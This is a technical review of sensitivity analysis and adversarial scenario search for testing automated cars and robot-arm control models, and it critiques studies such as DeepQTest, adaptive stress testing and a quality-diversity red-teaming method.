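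Yet the gap mattered a great deal for collisions, even though it had almost no measured influence on the score. When Khatun and colleagues looked for the safe range of each input, they narrowed the gap's range the most, from 0–80 metres to 64–80 metres. They also lowered the top speed of the car behind to 145 km/h and left the other two ranges unchanged.

Even these limits need checking, which Khatun and colleagues leave to future work. All three values can lie within the safe ranges when a car is travelling at 145 km/h, 64 metres behind another at 100 km/h, but it would reach the car ahead in about five seconds if neither changed speed.

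### A cheap substitute for the simulator

Few testers can run a detailed simulator 60,000 times. *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2021) estimates its sensitivity indices from 100 runs. These runs are used to train a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts outcomes for settings that were not simulated. The model assumes that similar settings lead to similar outcomes, and it estimates from the runs how quickly the outcome changes with each input. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger further from the known runs. Averaging the model's predictions over the input distribution then gives the indices without further simulation.

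The training runs don't have to follow the input distribution, because the averaging step applies it afterwards. In principle, a tester could therefore include an adversary's runs in the training data without knowing how likely the adversary was to choose them. The model would still have to be accurate in conditions the adversary rarely tried.

Batsch and colleagues studied two scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, and the outcome is the shortest time to collision during the run. In the second, the car comes up behind a slow traffic jam on a bend, and the outcome is whether it hits the last vehicle.

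| Scenario | Input | Range | First-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Speed of the car | 10–50 km/h | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian | Distance when the pedestrian steps out | 5–40 m | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Pedestrian | Speed of the pedestrian | 2–15 km/h | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Pedestrian | Range of the radar | 10–100 m | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian | Width of the radar's view | 45–150° | 0.01 | 0.02 |
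| Traffic jam | Speed of the car | 40–70 km/h | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Traffic jam | Width of the radar's view | 10–25° | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Traffic jam | Speed of the jam | 5–20 km/h | 0.13 | 0.41 |

In the pedestrian scenario, the encounter settings matter much more than the radar settings, but this is partly because of the ranges over which they vary. If all values in those ranges are equally likely, the radar's detection distance exceeds the pedestrian's distance in about 86 per cent of runs, so increasing it would rarely help.

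The paper contradicts itself about interactions. The first-order indices for the pedestrian scenario add up to 0.96, which leaves only about 4 per cent of the variance for interactions. But the same table attributes 55 per cent of the variance to the interaction between the two speeds, and none to distance. That would require a total index of at least 0.83 for the car's speed, not 0.48. The study is therefore more reliable on the small effect of the radar settings than on how the other three inputs combined.

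In the traffic-jam scenario, 56 per cent of the runs ended in a collision, and interactions explained about a third of the variance. The interactions may be due to the geometry of the bend. The radar points straight ahead and the bend has a radius of 50 metres, so a 10-degree view covers the lane for only about 9 metres and a 25-degree view for about 22 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 70 km/h gains about 27 metres on a jam moving at 5 km/h before it matches the jam's speed, which is more than either view covers. A car that brakes from 40 km/h behind a jam moving at 20 km/h gains less than 3 metres, which both views cover, so the width of the view matters only between these extremes.

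(The order of the top two inputs is uncertain here as well. A second set of figures in the paper puts the radar slightly ahead of the car's speed.)

The width of the radar's view is part of the car's design, unlike the weather or another driver's behaviour, so engineers can tell from its high sensitivity index which component to change.

### Comparing whole distributions

Variance can be a poor summary if a few extreme runs produce most of it. In *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues (2023) therefore used PAWN, which compares whole distributions of outcomes. They tested an automatic emergency brake in a simulation where a cyclist crosses in front of the car from behind an obstacle. They measured how far before the expected point of impact the car stopped, with a negative distance counting as a failure.

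They made 4000 runs, with seven inputs drawn independently and evenly from their ranges. PAWN then works as follows for each input.

1. Plot the cumulative distribution of the outcome over all the runs. For each distance *y*, this gives *F*(*y*), the share of runs in which the car stops at *y* or less.
2. Divide the input's range into equal slices. Coppola and colleagues used 20, with about 200 runs in each.
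3. Plot the same curve for the runs in each slice.
4. Find the largest vertical gap between each slice's curve and the overall curve: KS(slice) = max over *y* of |*F*(*y*) − *F*(*y* | slice)|.
5. Take the median of these gaps over all slices, or the maximum.
6. Compare the result with that of a dummy input that has no effect. Random variation alone gives the dummy a value above zero, so an input has to exceed it to count as influential.

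The choice between median and maximum can greatly change the PAWN index. System A from earlier, for example, fails exactly when fog exceeds 0.9. If fog density is divided into ten slices, the failure rate is 100 per cent in the densest slice, zero in the other nine, and 10 per cent overall. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the gap is the difference between a slice's failure rate and the overall rate, so it is 0.9 in the densest slice and 0.1 in the others. Fog's PAWN index is 0.9 by the maximum but only 0.1 by the median, even though fog explains every failure.

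| Input | Range | Median PAWN index |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the bicycle | 10–40 km/h | 0.365 |
| Speed of the car | 20–60 km/h | 0.320 |
| Slope of the road | −3.45° to 3.45° | 0.113 |
| Bicycle length | 1.4–2.0 m | below the dummy |
| Bicycle width | 0.50–0.65 m | below the dummy |
| Obstacle position, first coordinate | 0–10 m | below the dummy |
| Obstacle position, second coordinate | 2–20 m | below the dummy |

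The ranking of the three influential inputs did not change when Coppola and colleagues resampled the runs 50 times. They treat the other four inputs as possibly uninfluential, because an index below the dummy input's could mean a small effect or none. The indices were too high with fewer than 2000 runs and stabilised only at about 3500.

The car's speed ranks above the bicycle's when the maximum replaces the median, and it also ranks first when the comparison covers only negative distances. Coppola and colleagues describe this second analysis as an analysis of failed cases, but their formula keeps the passing runs in both curves and ignores only the gaps between the curves at positive distances. At a distance of zero, the height of each curve is the failure rate. The restricted index therefore reflects both how often the car fails and how far it overshoots, so it is closer to a target sensitivity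 analysis than to a comparison among failures.

A rough calculation shows why the car's speed has such a sharp effect. The brake acts 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision, but its delay and gradual build-up take up about a quarter of a second. A car travelling at *v* metres per second then has about 1.25*v* metres in which to stop, and it needs *v*²/12 metres. On a level road, it therefore cannot stop in time above 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. In the simulations, failures outnumbered passes above about 48 km/h.

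In its version of this test, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, fixes one influential input, the bicycle's speed, at 15 km/h. Coppola and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of car speed, obstacle position and slope based on that protocol. The car failed in ten of them, or 19 per cent, with a worst overshoot of 2.7 metres. In their own 4000 runs, it failed 30 per cent of the time, with a worst overshoot of 6.8 metres. Because the bicycle's speed never changed, the 54 tests revealed failures only at high car speeds.

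Neither failure rate applies to real roads. In the Naples runs, cyclist speeds are uniformly distributed between 10 and 40 km/h, so a third of cyclists ride faster than 30 km/h. Coppola and colleagues also warn that widening an input's range tends to raise its sensitivity index.

### Arriving at the same time

The number of influential inputs can differ between two similar junctions. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) varied three inputs in each of two simulated scenarios. In the first, the tested car turned right across the path of a pedestrian while a truck and another car blocked its view. The inputs were the tested car's starting position, the time the pedestrian waited and the other car's speed. In about 400 runs, the other car's speed made hardly any difference. The tested car never crossed that car's path.

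In the second scenario, another car drove straight across the junction and tried to arrive at the same time as the tested car. Three inputs set where the two cars were due to meet, when the other car started, and how far the tested car travelled before the other car's route began. Schütt and colleagues judged from plots of about 300 runs that all three mattered, but they did not calculate sensitivity indices. An optimiser that searches for dangerous runs had chosen which ones to simulate.

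In the first scenario, the dangerous runs lay along a diagonal when plotted by starting position and waiting time. The pedestrian crossed first on one side of the diagonal, and the car crossed first on the other. Whether a run was dangerous depended on the combination of the two inputs rather than on either one alone.

A simplified version shows how such a pattern affects the indices. Let the arrival times *x* and *y* be independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the car hit the pedestrian when they differ by less than 0.05. The failure rate is 9.75 per cent, the same as in system D. The two times together determine every failure, but learning *x* alone barely changes the estimated risk, because *y* is about as likely to match one value as another. Each input therefore has a first-order index below 0.001 and a total index above 0.999. PAWN would also miss the pattern, because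 it examines one input at a time and the failure rate is nearly the same in every slice.

### Choosing which parameters to vary

Testers can use these rankings to shorten the list of inputs before a search. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) offers a method for this that combines specification-based and optimisation-based test generation with an analysis of how sensitive a scenario's criticality is to each parameter. Its motivation is that too many parameters make testing less effective. In a motorway case study with three search methods, reducing parameter uncertainty helped some of them find critical scenarios, and the input values remained diverse.

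A tester who trusted the lane-change study's sensitivity indices would stop varying the gap and might fix it at the study's starting value of 65 metres. That value is within the safe range, so the search would miss collisions that happen only at shorter gaps. Before dropping a parameter, the tester should check that its total sensitivity index for failure is low, and still run a few tests at its extreme values.

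### Letting the hardest tests stand for the rest

Even a short list of parameters leaves many combinations. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems: What Really Matters and What Doesn't*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examine when a few critical configurations can stand for many tests. Tests on the same road layout can be ranked by how many safe courses of action they leave the car, with fewer options making a test more critical. The tester looks for the most critical tests that the car could still pass within its ordinary limits of braking and acceleration, and skips the easier ones.

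The limit excludes accidents that the tested car could not have avoided. Li and colleagues cite a method that gave other vehicles random starting positions and constant speeds. It produced 1109 accidents, all of them the other vehicles' fault according to an analysis. Li and colleagues prefer situations in which the tested car has to give way. The other vehicles can then follow preset movements, which makes the tests parametric.

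The shortcut depends on the autopilot being *rational*, meaning that if it passes a test, it also passes every less critical one. Suppose that only the gap to an approaching car varies, from 0 to 80 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, and that shorter gaps are more critical. A rational autopilot has a single threshold between failing and passing, and a tester can find this threshold in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the interval. If the autopilot may not be rational, the tester would need all 800 runs.

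To measure criticality, a parameter also has to rank scenarios by how dangerous they are, and waiting time alone does not. At the junction with the pedestrian, the danger was greatest when the car and the pedestrian arrived together, and it fell if the pedestrian waited for a longer or shorter time. Even a perfectly rational autopilot could therefore pass at both ends of the range and fail in the middle.

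The other assumption, *determinacy*, is that if the autopilot completes a manoeuvre from some starting state, it will also complete it from any intermediate state along the way. One successful run then covers all the shorter runs that begin partway through it.

Autopilots can break the first assumption because they choose between different ways of handling a situation. For example, a car joining a main road might wait when another car is 20 metres away and pull out safely when it is 80 metres away, but pull out and cause a collision when it is 45 metres away. It then fails an easier test than the one it passed by waiting. Determinacy can fail if the autopilot relies on what it saw earlier, because a test that starts halfway through the manoeuvre leaves out that history.

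Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots, and most did not satisfy these properties. They conclude that testers cannot currently get strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties, and they recommend that developers design for both rationality and determinacy.

A tester can look for exceptions by running some of the easier tests anyway. A single failure shows that the shortcut is unsafe for that autopilot. If 300 randomly chosen easier tests all pass, then by the rule of three up to about 1 per cent of all the easier tests could still fail, whereas a truly rational autopilot would fail none.

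## Adversaries that set the environment

After each run, an adversary that sets the environment scores how dangerous the run was. It then uses the score to choose the next values for settings such as fog and light, rather than following a fixed list of runs.

Some scores lead a search to push a strong parameter to its limit. For example, the car at the crossing travels at 25 miles per hour and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian is standing in the lane and fog limits the camera's view to 10 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at 2.2 metres per second. The impact speed rises to 4.1 metres per second when the view is 9 metres, and to 5.4 in the densest fog, when it is 8 metres. A search that rewards impact speed will therefore keep increasing the fog until it reaches the maximum. If the search rewards a small gap instead, every collision scores the same, so denser fog doesn't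 improve the score once the car hits the pedestrian. Fog at its maximum in a list of failures may therefore reflect the choice of score, and the car may well fail in thinner fog too.

The tester can change what the search finds. A cap on fog that always leaves a 12-metre view rules out this collision, so the search can only find others. A penalty for unlikely conditions has a milder effect. Suppose fog with an 8-metre view is ten times rarer than fog with a 10-metre view, and the score is the impact speed plus λ times the natural logarithm of the condition's probability. The denser fog gains 3.2 points from the faster impact but loses λ × ln 10 = 2.3λ for being rarer, so the thinner fog scores higher when λ is above about 1.4. Koren and colleagues' adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely moves in a similar way, but none of the searches below does.

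A diversity goal, which gives the search extra reward for new kinds of failure, would help in system D, where the search might otherwise return only failures in fog. But a search can easily vary the settings without finding different causes. In system A, a search for failures at ten different delays will find ten failures, all caused by fog.

### Weather mixed with traffic

Searches from 2022 and 2023 differ in which parts of the environment the adversary sets. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) varies the weather and the amount of traffic. *DeepQTest* adds vehicles and pedestrians during the drive, while *EpiTESTER* (Lu, Ali and Yue, 2023) places one vehicle and one pedestrian before the drive starts.

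| Search | Surroundings | Other agents | Changes during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Cloud, rain, time of day | Traffic density | No |
| *DeepQTest* | Traffic cones, traffic lights, road damage | Position and behaviour of vehicles and pedestrians | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Height of the sun, fog | Position and first manoeuvre of one vehicle; position, direction and speed of one pedestrian | No |

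Ramakrishna and colleagues tested a camera-based driving program called Learning by Cheating, which had a perfect score on the original CARLA benchmark. They compared random sampling of test settings with a search that tries similar settings after a bad result. They ran 100 tests per method in each of two simulated towns. The program failed in 17 per cent of the randomly sampled tests in one town and 13 per cent in the other, compared with 27 and 21 per cent of the tests chosen by the search. About half of the failures involved a collision, and the rest were traffic violations or unfinished routes.

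They plotted the tests by time of day, rain and cloud, and suggested causes from the plot, where the search's failures clustered mostly in heavy rain and at dusk. They did not measure how much each setting contributed to the failures. A search that keeps testing near each failure it finds will produce clusters whatever the cause, and this one started at dusk. The plot also leaves out traffic density, the fourth setting they varied. Two of the failures they show happened without rain. In one, the car hit a pillar at the end of a tunnel, and in the other it ran a red light.

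Ramakrishna and colleagues found the failures from the random tests harder to interpret because they were scattered. But these tests are better evidence about causes because their settings did not depend on earlier results.

### Weather copied from records

*DeepQTest* builds on DeepCollision, an earlier learning adversary that configured the car's surroundings with 52 commands and received a higher reward when a collision became more likely. DeepQTest has 142 commands, but its adversary can't control the weather. Instead, DeepQTest takes the levels of cloud, rain, fog and wetness recorded for a given place, date and time in OpenWeather, an online weather database, and copies them into the simulator. All four values come from the same record, so the adversary can't combine a downpour with a dry road and a clear sky. The experiments used four records for San Francisco, covering heavy rain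 and clear sky, each by day and by night. The restriction also excludes any realistic weather that isn't in those records.

Other rules limit what the adversary can do with objects. For example, a new pedestrian or car must appear at least 8 metres from the tested car, so that the adversary cannot cause a collision just by placing something in its path.

DeepQTest was much better than random commands at causing collisions with Apollo, an open-source driving program. For the version that rewards a short time to collision, the paper gives an effect size of 0.784, which is the chance that a DeepQTest run has more collisions than a random run, counting ties as half. If both kinds of run stopped at the first collision, DeepQTest's collision rate was 2 × (0.784 − 0.5), or 57 percentage points, higher.

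The paper also reports that DeepQTest produced more realistic collisions than DeepCollision, and in less time. Part of this advantage was built in. A scenario counted as realistic only if its weather changed slowly enough, for example by no more than 10 percentage points an hour for fog, and these limits came from the same database that DeepQTest copies. (The limit for wetness, 5 points an hour, looks too strict, since a heavy shower can soak a dry road in minutes.)

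The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rain, because it used separately trained adversaries for rain and clear sky. If the car crashed more often in the rain, the cause could be the rain or an adversary that had learned better.

### Learned weights for each setting

Lu and colleagues come closest to ranking the settings. They search with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the most dangerous combinations of settings found so far. A neural network influences how often the algorithm changes each of the ten settings. The network was trained to predict how close the car comes to anything else, using about 5000 random runs in which the car came within 5 metres of something. It gives each setting a weight between 0 and 1, which Lu and colleagues interpret as the setting's contribution to safety violations. The eight settings for the other vehicle and the pedestrian tended to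 have higher weights than sun and fog, and the other vehicle's sideways distance from the car had a weight close to 1.

That interpretation is too strong. The network calculates each setting's weight from the setting's name and the sensor images, without using the setting's value. The value also reaches the rest of the network by a path that bypasses the weight, so a setting with a weight of zero could still affect the prediction.

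The search results give the ranking only weak support. By the paper's effect sizes, the search's collision rate was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than an ordinary genetic algorithm's, depending on the opening scene. A version with equal weights did nearly as well. The learned weights raised the rate by 7 and 15 points in two of the four scenes and made almost no difference in the others. They also had little chance to help, because the search used them for at most about one value in a hundred.

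The low weight for fog may be a product of the simulator. The tested driving program, InterFuser, combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. CARLA's fog obscures the camera images but doesn't affect the lidar.

### A search with the fog held fixed

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, added the missing effect of fog on lidar to CARLA. In their model, fog droplets weaken each laser pulse and return echoes of their own. The lidar calculates distance from the strongest echo, so in dense fog it can report a nearby object that doesn't exist and miss the real one behind it.

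InterFuser first drove through eight fixed scenarios, ten times each. It passed 82.5 per cent of the runs in clear weather. When fog reduced visibility to 50 metres, it passed 76.3 per cent with CARLA's own fog and 50 per cent with the new fog model. A sensitivity analysis using CARLA's own fog would therefore have greatly understated fog's effect on InterFuser.

Li and colleagues then searched for failures of Apollo with the fog at 80 per cent (a visibility of 30 metres) in every run. The search could add vehicles and pedestrians, change their type or speed, and alter the height of the sun and the amount of water on the road. It kept a change if the car made more perception errors or came closer to other road users. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally kept a change that made the run less dangerous.

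The fog was the same in every run, so differences between runs must come from other factors, and the design can show which of these matter in dense fog. In one run, Apollo failed to detect a truck because the false echoes were at a similar height, and it hit the truck from behind. When a shorter vehicle replaced the truck, there was no collision. Li and colleagues also found about four times as many failures in 100 runs as an earlier search program, DriveFuzz, in the same fog. They credit both their list of factors known to be dangerous in fog and their wider choice of vehicle types, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

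The design cannot show that fog was unnecessary, because every run included it. Suppose a tester runs system B with the fog always above 0.8. The car then fails exactly when the delay exceeds 0.5, so the delay has a sensitivity index of 1 and fog has an index of 0, even though every failure needs the fog.

In replays in clear weather, the collision with the truck disappeared, and so did one with a pedestrian who suddenly crossed the road, so fog was necessary for both. But Li and colleagues attribute another of their six published cases mainly to planning and localisation. At a junction, the car was between the right-turn lane and the straight-on lane. Apollo misjudged which lane it was in and so could not turn right. That might also have happened in clear weather. They did not repeat the search with the fog set to zero, which would have shown how many failures Apollo has without it.

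### Searching 25 settings around a robot arm

The most recent of these searches, in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), varies only the surroundings. It tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, three models that control a simulated robot arm. Under the default conditions, the models succeeded in 96 to 98 per cent of attempts at ten tasks such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate".

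The adversary sets 25 numbers before each run. Ten give the objects' positions, and six give the camera's position and angle. The other nine give the light's position, the colour of reflections and the table's background colour. The search does not vary the arm's starting pose, although changing it in LIBERO-Plus hurt performance about as much as changing the camera's viewpoint.

If the adversary moves the bowl away from the plate, the instruction no longer makes sense. The program then moves the objects back by the smallest amount that makes the instruction valid, and lowers the search's score based on the size of the correction. This penalty keeps the task meaningful, but the conditions may still be unlikely.

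The robot attempts each environment four times, and the environment's score is the share of attempts that fail, except that an environment where all four fail scores zero. Zhao and colleagues make this exception because they want successful attempts to use for retraining. It also stops the search from pushing a strong setting to its limit, because a camera shift so large that the robot fails every time scores lower than a smaller shift that lets it succeed occasionally.

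The paper compared three ways of choosing environments, each limited to 3200 attempts, enough to test 800 environments. Random sampling drew all its settings from close to the defaults. Failure-only search drew eight environments at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, moved and reshaped the distribution towards those with the highest failure rates, and drew again. Quality-diversity search (Q-DEG) worked the same way, except that an environment scored lower if the search had already found similar ones.

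Q-DEG judges similarity by the model's internal activity at the start of an attempt. It reduces that activity to two numbers, which place the environment in one cell of a 100 by 100 grid. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and an environment's score is its failure rate minus the threshold. If the first environment in a cell has a failure rate of 0.75, it scores 0.75, and the threshold rises by a tenth of that, to 0.075. A second environment with the same failure rate scores 0.675, and an eleventh only 0.26. By then, an environment in an empty cell with a failure rate of 0.5 scores almost twice as much. When the search stops improving, it restarts from the worst environment in one of the occupied cells.

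### What the three searches found

All three methods found hundreds of environments with mixed results, meaning at least one failure and one success in four attempts. Failure-only search found about as many as Q-DEG for two of the models and fewer for π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. The environments that failure-only search found tended to cluster around a few settings. Q-DEG's environments were the most varied for all three models, measured by how differently the image-recognition network DINOv2 represented their opening views.

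Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's mixed-result environments and ran the original models on them again. These were the failure rates:

| Model | Random sampling | Failure-only search | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 71% | 72% | 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| π0.5 | 23% | 45% | 62% |

Q-DEG's environments were the easiest of the three for π0-FAST and the hardest for π0.5, so greater diversity didn't consistently make the failures milder or more severe.

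The 23 per cent failure rate in the last row shows that the counts include some environments that qualified by bad luck. An environment qualified if at least one of four attempts in it failed, so these environments had failure rates of at least 25 per cent when they were chosen, higher than on the second test. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.2 per cent of attempts at the default tasks. At that rate, at least one of four attempts fails about 14 per cent of the time, so if all 800 environments were only as hard as the default tasks, more than 100 would still qualify.

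The results also depended on the range of each setting. In another test, Zhao and colleagues drew each setting evenly from its whole valid range. Because the models failed nearly every attempt, an average of only 179 of 800 environments gave mixed results for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Sampling this widely shows that the models fail when every setting changes a lot, but gives little idea of which changes cause the failures.

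### Retraining on the failures

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the environments each method had found. The success rates for π0.5 were as follows.

| Tested on | Before retraining | Random sampling | Failure-only search | Quality-diversity search | Whole-range sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98% | 86% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Environments from random sampling | 77% | 78% | 83% | 88% | 77% |
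| Environments from failure-only search | 55% | 49% | 69% | 58% | 60% |
| Environments from quality-diversity search | 38% | 62% | 70% | 82% | 72% |
| Average | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% | 76% |

Q-DEG has the best average here by only about two points, and failure-only search did better on its own environments. Q-DEG's advantage was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, whose average rose from 61 to 79 per cent with Q-DEG and to 65 per cent with failure-only search. For π0-FAST, Q-DEG raised the average from 52 to 56 per cent, while the other two methods lowered it. Zhao and colleagues also report that Q-DEG did best on a physical robot arm, with 20 attempts per model at each of two tasks.

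The results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST are better evidence that diversity helped than those for π0.5, because failure-only search found about as many environments as Q-DEG for those two models. For π0.5, Q-DEG found more, so the retraining data differed in quantity as well as variety. The paper does not report how much results varied between repeated retraining runs for any of the models, so the smaller differences could be chance.

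### Do different settings mean different causes?

The failures Q-DEG finds look different from one another but may share a cause. Both of its measures of variety, the opening view and the model's initial activity, describe the situation before the arm has moved. Suppose the robot fails whenever the camera is turned by more than five degrees. Ten environments that share such a camera angle but have different table colours would look varied, and some might fall into different cells of the grid, but the robot would fail in all of them for the same reason.

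The retraining results are some evidence that the two sets of failures overlap. After retraining on the environments from failure-only search, π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts in Q-DEG's environments, up from 38 per cent. The two sets of failures may share causes, or practice in any unusual scene may help in others. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the influence of individual settings, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

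A freezing test could. The 25 numbers fall into four natural groups: the positions of objects (ten numbers), the camera (six), the light and its reflections (six), and the background colour (three). For each group, the tester would run two new searches on the original model:

1. Hold the group at its default values and search over everything else.
2. Search over that group alone, with everything else at its default values.

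Each search would start from scratch with 3200 attempts, the same number as the original, and have a random baseline under the same restrictions. Running each of the eight searches three times would take 76,800 attempts per model, plus the baselines.

The tester should compare failure rates over perhaps 20 fresh attempts in each of the worst environments, including those in which the robot always fails. Where it always fails, someone would need to check that the task is still possible, for instance by operating the arm by hand. The number of mixed-result environments is a worse measure because it can rise as the robot becomes safer. When every setting varied over its whole range, π0-FAST failed every time, so it had no such environments. With the camera back at its default position, it might succeed occasionally, and the count could jump from zero to hundreds.

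If failures almost disappeared whenever the camera was held at its default position, nearly all of them would depend on the camera, however varied the scenes looked. If failures remained common whichever group of settings was held at its default, and several groups could also cause failures on their own, the robot would have several separate weaknesses. If holding either the camera or the light at its default made the failures disappear, that would suggest they require changes to both.

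## Adversaries that act during the run

An adversary that acts during the run can respond to what the tested system has just done, unlike the searches over weather and camera angles. For example, it can send a pedestrian forward just as the car stops braking. But it can also make the same choice at every step, such as the largest sensor error allowed. In that case, a single fixed setting would have caused the same failure.

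### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

*Adaptive stress testing*, the method behind the crosswalk searches described earlier, looks for the most likely run that ends in failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out its general form. At each step *t*, a probability model says how likely the adversary's disturbance *x*ₜ is when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. The search then solves

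maximise Pr(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × Pr(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × Pr(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in failure.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the adversary can receive its reward one step at a time. The search can then use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward.

1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian at their starting positions.
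2. The adversary chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the measurements and lets the car respond.
4. If there is no collision, the adversary pays a penalty that is larger for less likely disturbances, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. A collision ends the run without further penalty. If time runs out first, the adversary pays a very large penalty, which increases with the distance between the car and the pedestrian.
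6. The learning program adjusts the adversary towards the choices that earned more, and a new run begins.

In the test by Koren and colleagues, a run without a collision loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian, while the best collision in their first set-up loses 62. In practice, any collision therefore scores better than any miss, and likelihood matters only for choosing between collisions. The search will return the most likely collision even if all the possible collisions are bizarre.

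Even the choice between collisions may not follow the probability model. Koren and colleagues replace the log-probability with a penalty of log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far a disturbance is from the average, relative to its usual spread. Their model gives each measurement error a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1. Compare one position error of a metre with ten errors of 10 centimetres each:

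| Errors | Penalty used in the search | Penalty from the bell curve itself |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1 metre | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Ten of 10 centimetres | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The search selects the failure with the smallest total penalty as the "most likely" one. It therefore selects the single large error over the ten small ones, even though the ten small ones are about 90 times as likely under the bell curve.

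Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible choices. Tree search left small measurement errors throughout the run. In the first set-up, its best collision had a penalty of 131, or 71 when the same path was rescored without the errors. The car was not driven again with perfect measurements, so the rescoring does not show whether the collision needed the errors.

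### When the adversary relies on sensor errors

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and tried to exclude collisions the car could not have avoided. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run.

Their definition of improper behaviour comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that specify safe distances and how a vehicle must respond when it gets too close. With their settings, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian in its lane has a safe distance of about 9 metres. Any closer, and it must brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity or harder. If the danger comes from someone approaching from the side, the car behaves properly as long as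 it doesn't move sideways towards them.

Corso and colleagues trained one adversary with the original reward and another with the new one, then sampled 1000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In their example, the car slows down and the pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In the example given, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Corso and colleagues attribute this failure to sensor noise.

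The new reward excluded collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, and the resulting example depended on a sensing condition instead. The adversary could still control every move the pedestrian made, but the measurement errors seem to have mattered more. The adversary could set the error anywhere from 0 to 1 at each step, so it could hold the error at 1 throughout. Averaging several measurements reduces random errors but does not remove a constant one. If the adversary used a constant error, a parametric test with the same error and an ordinary pedestrian might have found the same failure.

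A freezing test could settle this, with the starting positions and the rule for fault unchanged:

- Set every measurement error to zero and train a new adversary that controls only the pedestrian's acceleration.
- Let the pedestrian walk normally and train a new adversary that controls only the errors.
- Hold the errors at the worst constant value found, draw the pedestrian's movements from the ordinary model, and count the failures.

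If the failures to stop disappear in the first test but remain in the second, they require sensor errors but not an unusual pedestrian. The third test shows whether a constant error is enough to cause them.

Setting the errors to zero gives the car perfect sensors, which no real car has. The tester could also let the errors vary randomly by their usual amount instead of letting the adversary choose them. A failure that needs several errors in the same direction would then be rare rather than impossible, so the tester would need to repeat each run with new random errors.

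Corso and colleagues also tried to stop the search from finding the same failure repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search mostly found one kind of event with the original reward: the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. They added a reward for paths that differed from those in the best failures found so far. Ten different paths could still depend on the same sensor error.

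### Weather that changes at every step

Adaptive stress testing can disturb more than people and sensors. Sitorus and colleagues include weather among the possible disturbances, and Corso and colleagues include the friction of the road. An adversary could therefore thicken the fog or make the road slippery while the car is driving.

The tester would then need to model how weather changes, as well as how common each kind is. Koren and colleagues' model draws each disturbance independently of the last. If it drew fog density this way, dense fog could appear at one step and vanish at the next.

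Their penalty, log(1 + *M*), would be unsuitable even if the adversary controlled changes in the fog. Suppose the fog density normally changes by about 0.02 per step, and the car fails when it has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty would be 3.7 for a single jump and 28 for 40 ordinary changes, which would steer the search towards a sudden increase in fog. A penalty based on a bell curve with the same spread would be 800 for the jump and only 20 for the gradual change.

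Realistic fog may hardly change during a short test. The hourly limit in *DeepQTest* allows fog to change by less than 0.2 percentage points in a minute. But the fog around a car can change much faster when the car drives into a patch of it, so the model should include how fog varies along the road as well as over time.

### When no driver could have avoided the crash

An adversary with too much control over a pedestrian can make a test as uninformative as one in dense fog. If it puts the pedestrian in the lane 5 metres in front of the car, the car gets the same warning as in fog that hides everything beyond 5 metres. At the speed and braking assumed in the earlier fog example, the car hits the pedestrian at about 8 metres per second in both cases. Any car with the same speed and brakes would do the same, so testers learn nothing about this car's driving program from the collision.

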